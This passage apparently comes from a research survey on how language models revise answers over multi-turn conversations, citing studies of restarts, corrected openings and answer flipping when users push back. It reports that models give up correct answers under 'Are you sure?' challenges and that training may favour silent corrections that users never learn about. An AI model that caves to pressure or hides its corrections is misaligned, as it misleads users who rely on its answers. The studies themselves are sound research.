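Restarting did badly in these games and well in ERGO because ERGO removes only what the model said, while the restart in these games also discards the user's answers. The assistant then has to ask for them again and may misunderstand them again. In a test with hotel and travel requests, where one direct question could recover a lost detail, always dropping the suspect condition was more efficient than Loci's mixed policy.

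Llama was worse than Loci at finding its own misunderstandings. Repair guided by Loci took 41.1% fewer exchanges than repair guided by Llama's ranking of its likely errors. This may be because whatever made Llama misread an answer also affected its later diagnosis. But Loci has an easier task than a general chatbot would. It has a complete list of what the user might want, assumes that the user never changes their mind, and receives reliable answers when it checks a condition.

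### Correcting an opening that the user has already seen

An application can't restart a reply once the user has begun reading it. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for devices such as smartwatches where this problem is routine. A tiny model on the device, with 8 to 30 million parameters, immediately displays the first four to eight words of an answer. A large model elsewhere has to continue from them, much as it would from a prefill.

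The large model's instructions are to complete the sentence, but they allow it to change course if the opening is wrong. In the default mode, it writes "Correction:" and one sentence that changes course. In another mode, it uses a short bridging sentence without marking the error, and in a third it jokes about the error. The large model corrected the opening in 3.7–8.4% of queries. This rate doesn't measure how often it accepted a bad opening, so it can't establish that permission to correct solves the problem.

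The 15 participants in one study strongly preferred the bridging sentence and the joke to the explicit correction. If human preferences in post-training follow the same pattern, models could learn to hide their corrections. The study was small, and people might prefer an explicit correction when a mistake has serious consequences.

### When reconsidering does harm

Suppose a model's first answers are right with probability a. When it reconsiders, it corrects a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. The change in accuracy is

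(1 − a) · f − a · s

which is positive only if a is less than f / (f + s). A model that is right 90% of the time, corrects 30% of its mistakes and spoils 5% of its right answers gains 3 percentage points and loses 4.5. The more accurate a model already is, the more selective its doubts have to be.

Writing a new answer can be safer than revising the old one. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) describes a system that writes a new answer, guided by stored examples, when a checker judges the first one wrong. The system corrected 38.6% of wrong answers and made 4.5% of right ones wrong. At these rates, it improves overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 90% of first answers are right. A method based on repeated revision corrected about 9% of wrong answers and made 14% of right ones wrong, so it would improve accuracy only if fewer than about 39% of first answers were right. The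 stored examples may explain part of the difference.

A simple challenge from the user can make a model abandon many right answers. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" reduced one model's right answers from 133 to 67, because the model corrected 6 mistakes but abandoned 72 right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 10 and abandoned 9, which left its total almost unchanged. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated a challenge for nine turns. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 31.6% to as low as 26.8% with "Are you sure?" and from 31.5% to as low as 19.1% with "You are wrong".

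Reasoning models can also abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. In an example from *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Claude 4.5 correctly identified Mars as the Red Planet, then switched to Venus when the user said that most people disagreed but gave no new information about the planets.

Tsui's experiment did not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) added "Wait" whenever a reasoning model tried to stop early. They report that on 60 competition problems, the model changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right beyond about 7,000 tokens. However, their figures are inconsistent. From 8,000 tokens onwards, they count 61 changes to a wrong answer and 43 to a right one, which should have left the model with 18 fewer right answers, yet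 its accuracy rose slightly between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Their reading of individual cases is more useful. It found that in 54 of 80 changes from right to wrong, the model had explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it.

Models' expressions of doubt are only loosely related to errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered models' reasoning and found that doubt increased immediately afterwards, even when the change was harmless, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Harmful changes caused a larger increase, so the models could distinguish them from harmless ones to some extent. According to *FoE* (2026), reflection removes very few of the errors in reasoning models' solutions. In later solutions to the same problem, models more often refused to correct an error or only appeared to correct it.

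Kumar and colleagues' experiment with successful corrections is still the clearest evidence that training can make a model abandon right answers. The newer methods seem to do less harm. Lin and colleagues' model lost no accuracy on complete mathematics problems, and Chen and colleagues' method lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on them from 78.2% to 75.4%. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, the user's corrections were always right. A model that believed every correction would do well on those tests, but it would also accept a user's false claim that the capital of Australia is Melbourne. Lin and colleagues' test with a wrong hint from the user is somewhat reassuring about their own method, though it involved no argument over several turns.

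Both methods may also favour silent corrections. They judge the final reply by what the model would write after a single complete request. The model would be unlikely to begin that reply with "My earlier answer was wrong", because the context contains no earlier answer, so those words would count against the final reply. A user who had already acted on the earlier answer might then see a different one without being told that the first was wrong.

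Restarts can create a similar inconsistency. After ERGO rewrites the user's messages, the old replies may still be on the user's screen, but they are no longer in the model's context. If the user then asks for "the second option you gave me", the model has no record of that option. It can only respond with a clarifying question or a guess that may contradict its earlier replies.
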